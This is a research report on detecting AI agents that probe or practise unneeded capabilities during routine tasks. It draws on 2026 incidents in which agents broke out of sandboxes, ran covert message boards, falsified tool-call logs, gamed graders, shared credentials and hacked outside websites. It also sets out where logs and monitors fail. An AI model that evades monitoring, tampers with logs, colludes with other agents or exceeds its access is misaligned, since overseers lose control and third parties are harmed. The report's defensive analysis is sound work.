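# Detecting capability rehearsal hidden inside routine AI agent tasks

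## What capability rehearsal means and what an agent's logs record

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Organisations give agents large volumes of routine work, such as fetching records, installing patches and sorting support tickets. Cyber security agencies from five countries distinguish agents from earlier language-model systems by their autonomy, long-term planning and ability to pursue objectives that nobody has fully specified (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026).

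Capability rehearsal means using a task to test or improve an ability the task does not need, while the task's outcome looks normal. For example, an agent might give a customer the right report but, while preparing it, also find out which systems its login opens or get better at something nobody asked for. An agent might do this on purpose or because training happened to reward the habit. The definition covers both cases because investigators can seldom tell from a log why an agent did something. Rehearsal by human intruders has been documented, but the idea that an agent could spread it over thousands of ordinary tasks is so far mostly conjecture.

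In this report, a task is one assignment with a start, an end and a result that someone can check. During a task, the agent makes tool calls, which are requests to run a command, open a page or query a database. The action trace is the ordered record of those calls, with their inputs and results.

Rehearsal consists of probing, which gathers information about systems, permissions or limits, and practising, which makes later attempts at something more likely to succeed. Suppose an accounts department asks an agent for last quarter's invoices, and the agent returns them. If it also checks whether its login can read the payroll table, it has probed. If it rewords a refused request until one version goes through, and saves that version in a notes file that its next task will load, it has practised. The notes file is a carry-over store, meaning anything that keeps what an agent learned in one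 task for use in another, and without one the agent loses what it learned when the task ends.

The word "need" in the definition is hard to apply because agents have to look around before they start work. In SC Media's *AI agents are already exploring your network*, security engineer Harshad Sadashiv Kadam points out that two agents can make identical calls to the same internal tool, one to do its job and the other to map what it can reach. Kadam offers this as a practitioner's observation, without measurements, but the argument doesn't depend on them. A workable test is to ask whether the task would have come out the same without the call. Even if it would have, the call is only a reason to look closer, because agents also misread instructions, repeat themselves and open the wrong file. The test is also harder to apply to a loosely worded task, which has no fixed list of needs to compare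 the trace against.

### Sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging

Rehearsal resembles three kinds of misbehaviour that researchers have already named, which are sabotage, reward hacking and sandbagging. Sabotage means harming the task, for instance by returning invoices with altered totals. Reward hacking means gaming the score, for instance by arranging a file so that it passes the automatic check even though half the invoices are missing. The five countries' agencies illustrate the broader pattern, specification gaming, with an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. Sandbagging means hiding an ability, for instance by reporting that it cannot write a query it could easily write.

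Sabotage damages the product, reward hacking opens a gap between the product and its score, and sandbagging makes an agent perform worse on one occasion than on another. Rehearsal leaves the product, the score and the performance as they should be, so a defender can detect it only from the agent's extra steps. The categories overlap in practice. An agent that finds a way to fool a checker and saves it for next time is both reward hacking and rehearsing, and rehearsal may be preparation for sabotage.

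### The SolarWinds trial run

SolarWinds makes Orion, network-management software that many large firms and much of the US federal government used in 2019. Intruders whom the US government identifies as Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's systems and eventually hid a backdoor, later named SUNBURST, in Orion updates. Before that, they appear to have used the October 2019 release of Orion to test whether they could insert code into the product, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021). Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* describes the inserted material as empty classes, which are code containers with nothing in them. The release went out to customers (Krebs on Security, 2021). The US Government Accountability Office's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) called the episode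 a "dry run".

The intruders followed with the real backdoor on 20 February 2020 and removed it from SolarWinds' build environment that June. The company learned of the attack only on 12 December 2020, about fourteen months after the trial release.

Published dates for the early stages differ. Using SolarWinds' first timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported a break-in on 4 September 2019 and a first test on 12 September, and TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019* reported that the tests ran through November. In May 2021 SolarWinds said it now believed the intruders had maintained access and surveillance for at least nine months before the October test run, which means they were inside by about January 2019. It still could not say exactly when or how they got in (*An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*). The revision did not change the date of the trial, which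 took place in autumn 2019, four to five months before the backdoor.

The episode fits the definition closely. SolarWinds found that the intruders had probed its systems through reconnaissance before the trial. They then practised on a live product, using a payload that did nothing, and the outcome looked normal because Orion still compiled and shipped. They also took care to keep builds working during the real attack. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security firm that worked on the investigation, found several safeguards against build failures in the tool used for the real insertion, since a failed build would have sent developers looking for the cause. The copy CrowdStrike examined dates from February 2020, so it is evidence about the attack and only indirectly about the trial.

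The later backdoor showed what the empty classes were for. If the intruders had stopped in November 2019, a reviewer who found the classes would probably have assumed a programmer had left them behind. Investigators worked backwards from a known attack through terabytes of data, including old firewall logs, access-control logs and records from the build systems. Someone trying to recognise rehearsal before an attack has similar records but no known attack to work backwards from.

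### The layers of evidence

An agent's activity can leave marks in six places. They differ in what they show, and just as much in who writes them.

| Layer | What it shows | Who writes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | Whether the job ended well | The agent delivers it; a user or an automatic check judges it | Looks normal in rehearsal, by definition |
| Tool-call log | Each call with its inputs and result, in order | Usually the software that runs the agent | Often sits where the agent's own tools can change it |
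| Host log | Programs started, files opened or changed | The operating system | An agent with administrator rights may be able to alter it |
| Network log | Connections, destinations, amounts of data | A gateway or firewall | Rarely ties a connection to a particular task |
| Identity log | Logins, permissions granted and refused | The server that issues permissions | Shows that access was allowed, and nothing about the need for it |
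| Written reasoning | The plan the agent sets down as it works | The model itself | May be incomplete or untrue |

The tool-call log is the action trace itself. OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises monitoring data, has a draft common format for it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, an identifier for the conversation, and the kind of operation, such as running a tool or retrieving data. A companion list, OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, adds fields for a tool call's identifier, arguments and result. The draft makes the system instructions and the messages the model received opt-in, so an operator who keeps the defaults may have a record of every call but not of the request that prompted them. This default is sensible for ordinary debugging, since those texts are long and may be private,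 but it leaves a serious gap for detecting rehearsal, because nobody can judge whether a call was unnecessary without knowing the task.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record much more: inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including the plans an agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Of these records, only the written reasoning bears directly on purpose. Kadam's two agents made identical calls, but one might write that it is checking a table for the invoice numbers and the other that it wants to see what else the login gives access to. However, the suspected model writes this text itself, and the five countries' agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown or constraint. A plan that openly describes rehearsal is therefore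 strong evidence of it, but an innocent plan is only weak evidence that no rehearsal took place.

It also matters who can write to the tool-call log. Operating systems protect their logs with strict permissions and with files that programs can add to but not rewrite. But most agents, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-on skills can overwrite. Greenblatt (2026) reported that OpenAI agents trying to trick a test's scorer in July 2026 also tried to tamper with logs. Storing a log away from the agent doesn't protect it if the agent has permission to change or delete it. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an update agent with broad write access installs a security patch and also deletes the firewall logs because the same request told it to.

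Logs are commonly signed, or their entries chained together mathematically, so that later edits show. Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that this is not enough to establish that every action had permission. In one hypothetical case, an agent sends two emails, both with permission. In another, it sends the same two and a third without permission, and its side leaves the third out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict in both and cannot soundly conclude that every email had permission. Signatures do not help because they protect only the entries that exist. If all the agent's email passed through a gateway that another team ran and that recorded every message, the gateway's records would show the third email and distinguish the two cases.

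*Hearsay*, a preprint cited by Zhao, offers some experimental support. A hash chain (the mathematical linking just mentioned) over a log that the agent's own software kept about itself caught none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. The sample is small and the researchers planted the cases by hand, but the difference is in the direction one would expect from the proof.

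One authenticated entry, such as a query to the payroll table in the database's own log, can show that an agent accessed something its task did not require, but no number of clean entries in the agent's own log can show that it never did. Host, network and identity logs are valuable mainly because another party writes them. However, they may not identify who acted. In Zhao's invented example, a gateway records four emails from an agent's account but the agent's signed log contains only three, and nobody can tell who sent the fourth because a person may have used the same account. Outside logs become useful for detecting rehearsal when each agent has its own account and a shared identifier links every entry to the task that caused it.

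### False alarms and a worked example

Any detector that reads these logs will make mistakes, and three numbers are needed to describe them. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags. The base rate is the share of all tasks that really are of the kind it looks for, whether or not it flags them. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct:

precision = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false alerts)

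People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that aren't worth reading. A false positive rate of 1% means that 1% of harmless tasks trigger an alert. The share of alerts worth reading also depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common rehearsal is among all tasks.

One of Zhao's examples shows how a detection score can depend on the base rate. A benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources scores methods for spotting agents with more privileges than their task requires. It includes a deliberately naive baseline that flags every configuration. The scoring measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms. The baseline scored 0.154 on one source and 0.763 on another, entirely because the sources had different shares of over-privileged configurations. If that share is p, the baseline has precision p and misses nothing, so its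 F1 is 2p/(1 + p). The two scores therefore correspond to base rates of about 8% and 62%.

Base rates for rehearsal would presumably be far lower. In an invented example, a company's agents complete 10,000 data-retrieval tasks a day, and a monitoring rule flags any task in which an agent accesses a resource (a file, table, account or service) that the task did not need. Ten of the day's tasks contain rehearsal, a base rate of 0.1%, and the rule flags all ten. It also flags 1% of the ordinary tasks, in which an agent opened the wrong folder or searched more widely than necessary.

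These figures are assumptions, and they favour the defender in two ways. A real rule would miss some rehearsal, especially rehearsal that uses only resources the task needs. The example also assumes that somebody can state which resources the agent needed for each of 10,000 tasks.

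## How routine tasks could let an agent probe or practise

The worked example assumed that ten of a day's 10,000 tasks contained rehearsal. An agent could gain something from rehearsing in such work only under four conditions:

- slack: the task leaves room for tool calls it does not need;
- feedback: the agent can tell whether those calls worked;
- a carry-over store: something keeps the result for a later task;
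- a passing outcome: the task still satisfies the user or automatic check that judges it.

Suppose the agent that fetches invoices may make 100 calls per task and needs only 12, which leaves it slack. It can use a spare call to try the payroll table, and it gets feedback when the database either returns rows or denies access. Its notes file serves as a store for what it learns. The outcome still passes because the accounts department receives the right invoices and nobody counts the calls. The agent needs all four conditions. Without slack, the extra call would make it fail its task. It would learn nothing without feedback and would forget what it learned without a store. If the task fails, somebody is likely to open the trace.

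Slack and feedback are hard to remove because ordinary work depends on both. To recover from a mistyped command, an agent needs spare calls and the error message. Operators can still limit the slack. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke out of their sandbox, the isolated environment around them, and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that models were more likely to probe the sandbox the longer they could work on a task.

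### The carry-over stores

Defenders can do the most about the store, which is where an agent keeps what it has learned. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) separates changes that persist in a model's learned parameters from those that persist in reusable material around the model, such as files. People can read files, which they can't do with a lesson stored across billions of numbers. Five stores are worth checking.

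| Store | What it keeps | For how long | Where a defender can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Habits and skills that training rewarded | Until the developer retrains or withdraws the model; successors built from it may inherit them | Training records; tests of the model before and after training |
| Memory and skill files | Written lessons, procedures, code | Until someone edits or deletes them | The files and their version history |
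| Summaries passed between contexts | The model's short account of its work so far | Usually until the task ends | The agent software's logs, if they hold both the summary and the full trace |
| Shared services | Files, names or records left in a system that several agents use | Until someone cleans or rebuilds the service | The service's contents and access log |
| Other agents | Whatever another agent has read and still has in its context | While that agent runs, or longer if it writes the information down | Messages between agents; the receiving agent's trace |

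A model's weights change through training. For agents, this is often reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions from attempts that scored well. Because nobody can look up what a particular attempt taught the model, a defender has to compare its behaviour at different points. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this with two small models that trained for 200 steps on coding problems the models had generated themselves. They tested the models every ten steps and found that their responses to harmful requests gradually became less safe. A company that rents a model usually has no training records to examine, so it can only test each new version. The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works for that company, so changes to them matter to it mainly when the developer releases an update.

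Memory and skill files are the easiest store to open, but a harmful line in one can look ordinary. A skill is a saved procedure, often a single text file. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks a coding agent to write a script that sends a project's local settings to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard set-up. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard set-up, and the agent follows the saved skill and sends the settings out again. A reviewer who saw only the second request would not know where the behaviour came from.

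When a long task outgrows the amount of text a model can take in at once, the agent's software replaces the early part of the trace with a summary that the model writes. That summary can store what the agent has found. It might omit the unnecessary call to the payroll table but keep the fact that the table was readable, so a defender needs the full trace as well. According to OpenAI, the July agents' attempts at log tampering included misuse of this summary step, but none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool calls altered the logs its graders and monitors saw.

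Shared services and other agents can also act as memory, and they are easier to overlook because nobody installs them for that purpose. In May 2026, OpenAI agents in training began leaving notes in an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), such notes usually began as external memory, and other agents then found them and replied. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service in early July, but by 8 July agents had started a new message board in a different form. OpenAI had trained these agents while the first board existed, and it thinks this reinforced their habit of improvising such channels. Clearing the service did not change the agents' weights, so any such habit would have remained.

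Agents on the new board passed knowledge directly to one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 participating agents and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About ten hours after the board opened, its founder gave a dossier of unfinished work to a newcomer with the same task, so an agent's findings could outlast its own run.

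### Why a frozen model with no store gains nothing

The probability that a language model takes a given action depends only on its weights and its context, which is the text in front of it. The context grows during a session as results come back, so the agent can learn a good deal within a single long task. When the session ends, the software discards the context. If the next session uses the same weights and its context contains only standing instructions and a new task, the earlier session has no effect on the probability of any action.

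A frozen agent that opened the payroll table on Monday therefore retains no knowledge of that access on Tuesday. It may try again for the same reason, which is a security problem, but not one that grows from day to day.

Mao and colleagues came close to testing this directly. They ran 21 combinations of four agent programs, all using the same underlying model, and several methods for turning finished tasks into saved skills. Each run started with nine tasks from a simulated attacker and nine related harmless ones, in alternating groups of three, and ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Every task began in a fresh environment with an empty conversation. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, so any later change in behaviour had to come through it.

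All 21 combinations saved at least one unsafe skill. Nineteen retrieved one in the final session, and 15 did harm there. Agents without an evolving library had harm rates near zero. In 12 of the 15 harmful combinations, the agent also finished more of its harmless work than it did without a library, so an agent can achieve a passing outcome while something else goes wrong. Harm increased after very little exposure. In two combinations that the researchers studied more closely, harm in the final session rose from 16.0% to 35.3% after the first three attacker tasks, and to only 41.3% after six more.

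The experiment shows that a bad procedure in a store can end up in harmless tasks. It is much weaker evidence about rehearsal, because an attacker supplied the procedure and the agents did not have to look for it.

Few real deployments are as well controlled as this laboratory. An agent may leave a comment in shared code or a record in a customer database and read it again a month later. A developer may also train the next model on logs of deployed work, so that model could learn from a session that seemed to leave nothing behind. An operator can say that an agent has no store only after listing everything it can write to and later read, and finding out what happens to its logs.

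### What agents have learned from their own past tasks

A written memory can improve an agent's performance even when the model's weights never change. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave frozen models a memory that started empty. After each task, the model judged whether it had succeeded and wrote short lessons. Before the next task, software retrieved the most relevant lessons and added them to the model's instructions. On WebArena, a test of web navigation, the success rate rose from 40.5% to 48.8% for one model, from 46.7% to 53.9% for a second and from 41.7% to 46.3% for a third. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the success rates of the two models tested rose from 34.2% to 38.8% and from 54.0% to 57.4%, and they also needed fewer steps.

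The feedback behind these gains was rough. On the shopping tasks, the model judged its own success correctly only 72.7% of the time, and simulated accuracies between 70% and 90% all led to similar results. Adding lessons from failed attempts also raised success on those tasks from 46.5% to 49.7%. An agent rehearsing a capability could presumably make do with equally poor feedback, and would benefit from recording refused requests as well as granted ones.

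Other experiments suggest that self-improvement is much less dependable. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) compared six ways of having a model write skills, five of which revise the skill after each round of practice. Across six benchmarks, the six methods produced 36 final skills, 21 of which improved results on the practice tasks. On new tasks of the same kind, five of those 21 kept the whole improvement, 13 kept part of it and three kept none. Some of the skills that transferred poorly had turned a specific detail into a general rule. In one, an instruction to create a summary file when a task required it became an instruction to always create one.

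In *EvoAgentBench*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks so that every test task shared a reusable procedure with at least one training task, which meant that practice could help. Procedures the researchers curated helped in all four kinds of work, but none of the three automatic methods helped in every setting. *SkillsBench* (2026) found a wider gap between human-curated and model-written skills. Agents using skills that a model had written for itself scored 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points below agents with no skills, while human-curated skills added 18.2 to 24.8 points.

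These results fit poorly with the "capability ratchet" that *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes, in which a self-modifying agent almost never loses an ability it has gained. Files persist, but much of what agents write in them is useless or harmful, and people can delete it. The argument is more persuasive for permissions, which tend to stay in place until somebody removes them.

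All the gains above were in abilities that the tasks called for. Ouyang and colleagues tested web agents on web tasks and coding agents on coding tasks, and Piao and colleagues explicitly exclude transfer between types of task. Shao and colleagues did find a change outside the assigned work, but it was a change in safety. After a coding agent built up a memory over three rounds of software repair, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The rate at which it carried out those requests successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so it still failed at most of the requests it no longer refused. The agent became more willing to write harmful code, but the experiment does not show that it became better at doing so.

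The closest reported gain in ability comes from robotics. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, cites work in which self-improving robots acquired manipulation skills beyond those in their training data. This is quite different from an office agent learning to map a network. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "capability creep" in a setting closer to office work, but its example of a customer-service agent that writes itself a skill for sending bulk email is only an illustration.

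The missing experiment would not be hard to design. *AgentStream* (2026) measures what an agent has gained from a series of tasks by comparing it with the same model given an empty memory store. Researchers could give an agent a thousand invoice tasks, then ask it to find every table its login can read in a test copy of the company's network. They would run this test once with the agent's accumulated notes and once without them. Any difference would measure how much the notes from the invoice tasks helped the agent find tables, even though those tasks did not require such a search.

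### Deliberate and reward-driven rehearsal

To rehearse deliberately, an agent would need a hidden aim that lasts beyond the current task. It would have to choose tool calls that will be useful to it later, still produce a normal-looking result, and save what it learned where a future session will read it.

Reward-driven rehearsal can develop even if probing only occasionally raises the score. Suppose a training task is broken, so that the intended method always scores 0, but one in 50 attempts that probe the surroundings finds another way to pass and scores 1. Attempts with probing then average 0.02, while those without it average 0. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to strengthen probing, provided the grader scores only the result and deducts nothing for the extra calls.

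OpenAI describes a training task much like this. An agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser had far more privileges than the job required, and used them to change the time. It received a positive reward. All four conditions were present, with the weights as the store, and a hidden aim isn't needed to explain the episode. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the July incident.

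The two kinds of probing should leave different patterns in a log. Reward-driven probing should cluster in situations where training rewarded it, and OpenAI found it especially common when expected tools or internet access were missing. The models also wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automatic grader. An agent with a hidden aim would have reason to probe during easy tasks that nobody reviews, and to write as little about it as possible. This second pattern is a prediction. The July incident can't be used to check it, because Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could pass.

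Some of those agents did behave in ways that look like preparation. They ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, to produce information for the group. OpenAI also found agents collecting access and credentials that didn't help with their own assignments but might help the other agents. This took planning, but the agents discussed it openly on their message board, and their experiments risked the normal-looking outcome that rehearsal depends on.

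A model could also probe out of habit because training rewarded probing, while ordinary memory software saves the results to a file because they look useful. The findings would then accumulate even though neither the model nor its operator intended it. This is conjecture, but researchers have already observed each part separately. OpenAI's response starts with training, through wider use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did.

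### Whether a capable model needs practice

Practising on routine tasks would probably do little for a capable model's general skill. The model has already made an enormous number of attempts in training, so a few hundred office tasks are unlikely to make it much better at programming or breaking into systems. Experiments give this view some support. Written memory added only three to nine percentage points in tests by Ouyang and colleagues, and in *SkillsBench* agents did worse with skills they had written themselves.

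An agent can't learn from general training which tables its login can access in one company's database, which server still accepts an old password, or how many failed attempts set off an alarm, so it has to find these things out while working in that system. Some practice is also specific to one system, because a wording that gets past one filter may fail on another.

The July agents show how little general ability helps with such details. They were skilled enough to break into a company's servers, but they misunderstood how their test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that the test asked them to capture. The test's published description led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes, but OpenAI's own version didn't check this. Some agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the right answer,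 which did nothing for their scores.

An agent that can probe a system and exploit what it finds in the same session has no reason to spread the work over many tasks. Spreading it out makes sense when each task leaves room for only a few extra calls, or when one conspicuous failure would end the attempt. Such a failure would have ended the SolarWinds intrusion, and the intruders, though skilled, ran a trial first.

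Rehearsal, if it occurs, will probably consist largely of probing. Defenders can check an agent's memory file for facts about the organisation's systems that no assigned task required, such as a list of readable tables in the notes of an agent that only fetches invoices. These facts go out of date when someone changes a password or withdraws a permission, so an agent that relied on them would have to keep checking them, and each check would add another entry to the logs.

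## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

The incidents of 2026 produced two sets of evidence about probing. OpenAI kept transcripts of the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, and let outside investigators read more than a thousand of them. Independent researchers also found traces that agents had left on public websites while looking up ordinary facts. It is much harder to tell why an agent did something from these traces, which are mostly bare web requests, than from the transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

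### Twelve weeks of warning signs

OpenAI's agents left notes for one another on Artifactory, a package service, and most of the early signs of trouble appeared there. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, which reconstructs the events.

| Date (2026) | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Wrote the first known file to Artifactory | No response reported |
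| 12 May | Left the first note there for other agents | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, a team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on Artifactory; swept the network for open ports | An alert on 27 June; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | An alert on 5 July; responders found an unauthorised account and rebuilt the service |
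| 8 July | Regained internet access and started a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | No alert reported; Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert about unusual identity-related calls; responders began stopping runs that day |

The earliest episodes that OpenAI explains happened during ordinary tasks. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents but had no internet access. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the documents, and accidentally left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent needed a protein-database file that it couldn't reach, so it uploaded a note asking any other agent that had the file to share it. Its reasoning, which OpenAI published, suggests it didn't expect this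 to work. OpenAI gives no reason for the file of 20 April, which could have been an accident, a test or something else.

An identity log would have shown little wrong, because the agents built their message board on Artifactory with a shared login that OpenAI had given them, and they exploited no flaw to do it. The agents were there to download packages, so their uploads might have stood out in Artifactory's own log, but only to someone who had already decided that uploads were unusual.

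People noticed some of the later signs. The alert on 27 June concerned a port sweep, in which a program checks many network ports to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether models can exploit software flaws, and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the network. On-call staff still advised against stopping the run. OpenAI doesn't explain that advice, though a port sweep during a hacking test would look a lot like assigned work. When Artifactory failed a week later, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or why it mattered.

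OpenAI had three warnings before the intrusion: the board activity in late May, the port sweep and the outage. Nobody connected them in time, and the company now accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals. Even after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI first contacted it as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence of its agents' involvement until 20 July, after the alert about its own systems.

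The early July repair didn't last long either. OpenAI brought the rebuilt Artifactory online early on 6 July. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day, but agents got through less than two days after the rebuild. The failed attempts were a possible signal, since they came just after OpenAI had closed the earlier routes.

### What OpenAI found in its training records

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from past training and evaluation runs, using monitoring models it had improved with hindsight to recognise the behaviour involved. The review found that out-of-bounds probing rose over a training run. Much of that probing consisted of searching for hidden files or evaluation code, inspecting network or system settings, and testing the limits of the tools provided.

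In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could only send inputs to a hidden copy and compare the outputs. The agent found a way to access the copy, pasted it into its submission and received a positive reward. In its reasoning, the agent briefly considered whether this was allowed, then continued. A check of the submission alone would have found a working library.

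This is good evidence that training sometimes rewarded probing and that probing became more common, but weaker evidence that the rewards caused the increase. OpenAI does not report training the same model without those rewards for comparison, and a monitor that reads reasoning could also register a rise if the model only became more explicit about what it was doing. The published trend covers only part of one run.

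The same review found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents, such as passing data, rose sharply during training. The overall rate stayed roughly constant, so anyone tracking only that rate would have missed the increase.

Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, though such tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym (198 of 898). An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any other task (93% spread over 198 tasks, against 7% spread over 700). Part of that gap may arise because an agent that solves its task can stop, while one that is stuck has more time to find the board and more reason to ask for help.

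The July agents also ran without many of the safeguards OpenAI gives its customers. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran a model with the software and standing instructions of its commercial coding product, and the model's tendency to compromise systems outside its task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. A company therefore can't use the July rates as an estimate for its own invoice agents, even if those agents might probe in similar ways.

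### What outside investigators could check

Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Wijk and colleagues estimated that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the board's users were a small minority. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

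The investigators tested how complete their data was by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity. But OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for signs of contact with the board, so the data would probably miss an agent that probed alone and left no message, which is the kind a study of rehearsal would most need to include.

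Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), far too much for three people to read, so the researchers delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with an innocent-looking description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

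OpenAI also set limits on the inquiry. It chose the dates, could redact non-public information, and did not let the investigators run the main model involved, which it had locked away. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. The findings about rising rewards for probing therefore rest on OpenAI's account alone.

The two accounts differ most visibly over the reliability of the logs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, or at least 96. The agents had broken into the part of the system that carried out their tool calls, which let them appear to run one command while running another or returning an invented result. All the falsifications the researchers found were small, obvious tests, and the setup steps remained visible in the transcripts. OpenAI says that none of the tampering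 it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive.

Neither account explains the difference, but both could be true. If an agent made a machine return a false result, the log could accurately record that result and so contain false information without anyone having altered it. A tool-call log is therefore only as reliable as the machine that produced the results. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so whether this explains the difference remains open.

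### Probing during ordinary lookups

Agents behaved similarly on the open web while answering questions unrelated to security. In early September, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, apparently OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own. The test seems to have been a web research benchmark, and the software developer Simon Willison noted that the exchanges went on for weeks.

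Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI models' behaviour, then found related activity on urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses. Agents had apparently been using the service to reach pages they couldn't open directly. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attempts to break into public data providers: the University of New Mexico's digital library on 25–26 May, the statistics site Data USA on 28 May, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20–21 June. In each case the agents were trying to retrieve data and turned to hacking techniques after normal requests failed. The researchers linked the last two attempts to the agents from the wiki.

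Each attempt involved only a few probes, and the researchers found no sign that any had succeeded, but they warned that their public records were incomplete. On the day they published, Australia's government announced that OpenAI agents had got into several of its websites, probably including the one the researchers had described. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that an agent gained unauthorised access to non-public government information. A failed attempt in a public record may therefore be only part of what an agent did.

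The recorded activity also seems to have escalated over time. In November 2025, possible agents were using urlquery.net for what looked like simple lookups, such as theme-park statistics. On 6 March 2026, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement figures first requested them directly, then tried a service that converts web pages to text, and finally packed a small program into a web address. Thousands of requests used the same technique from mid-April, and the hacking attempts followed in May and June. Cable and colleagues write that the evidence is "consistent with, but does not prove," learning over one or more training runs.

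That caution is justified because the November evidence is weak, and the researchers are less sure that it involves the same agents. Harder questions, more agents or a switch to a more capable model could each produce the same sequence without any agent having learned from the earlier requests. OpenAI's finding that probing increased during training makes learning a more plausible explanation, but nobody has publicly matched the web requests to particular training runs.

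A later case shows how hard it can be to tell probing from clumsy work. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, apparently to answer one benchmark question about school counsellors and racial harassment in four states. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", and 99.6% of those used the combination of search fields the question required.

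The site identifies each state by a number, and agents often had to work out such codes by trying them in order. But in the 40 seconds before one crude hacking attempt, one or more agents tried a blank and state numbers such as zero, minus one and 999. These might have been guesses at how the site worked or tests of how it handled bad input. The researchers say the purpose is unclear without the agents' reasoning. The hacking attempt failed, and the department reported no impact on its services.

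Hostile requests can also be a small part of the traffic. The same researchers separately examined 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada connected to a search for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Only 13 (1.4%) carried attack material. The researchers do not confidently attribute these requests to OpenAI.

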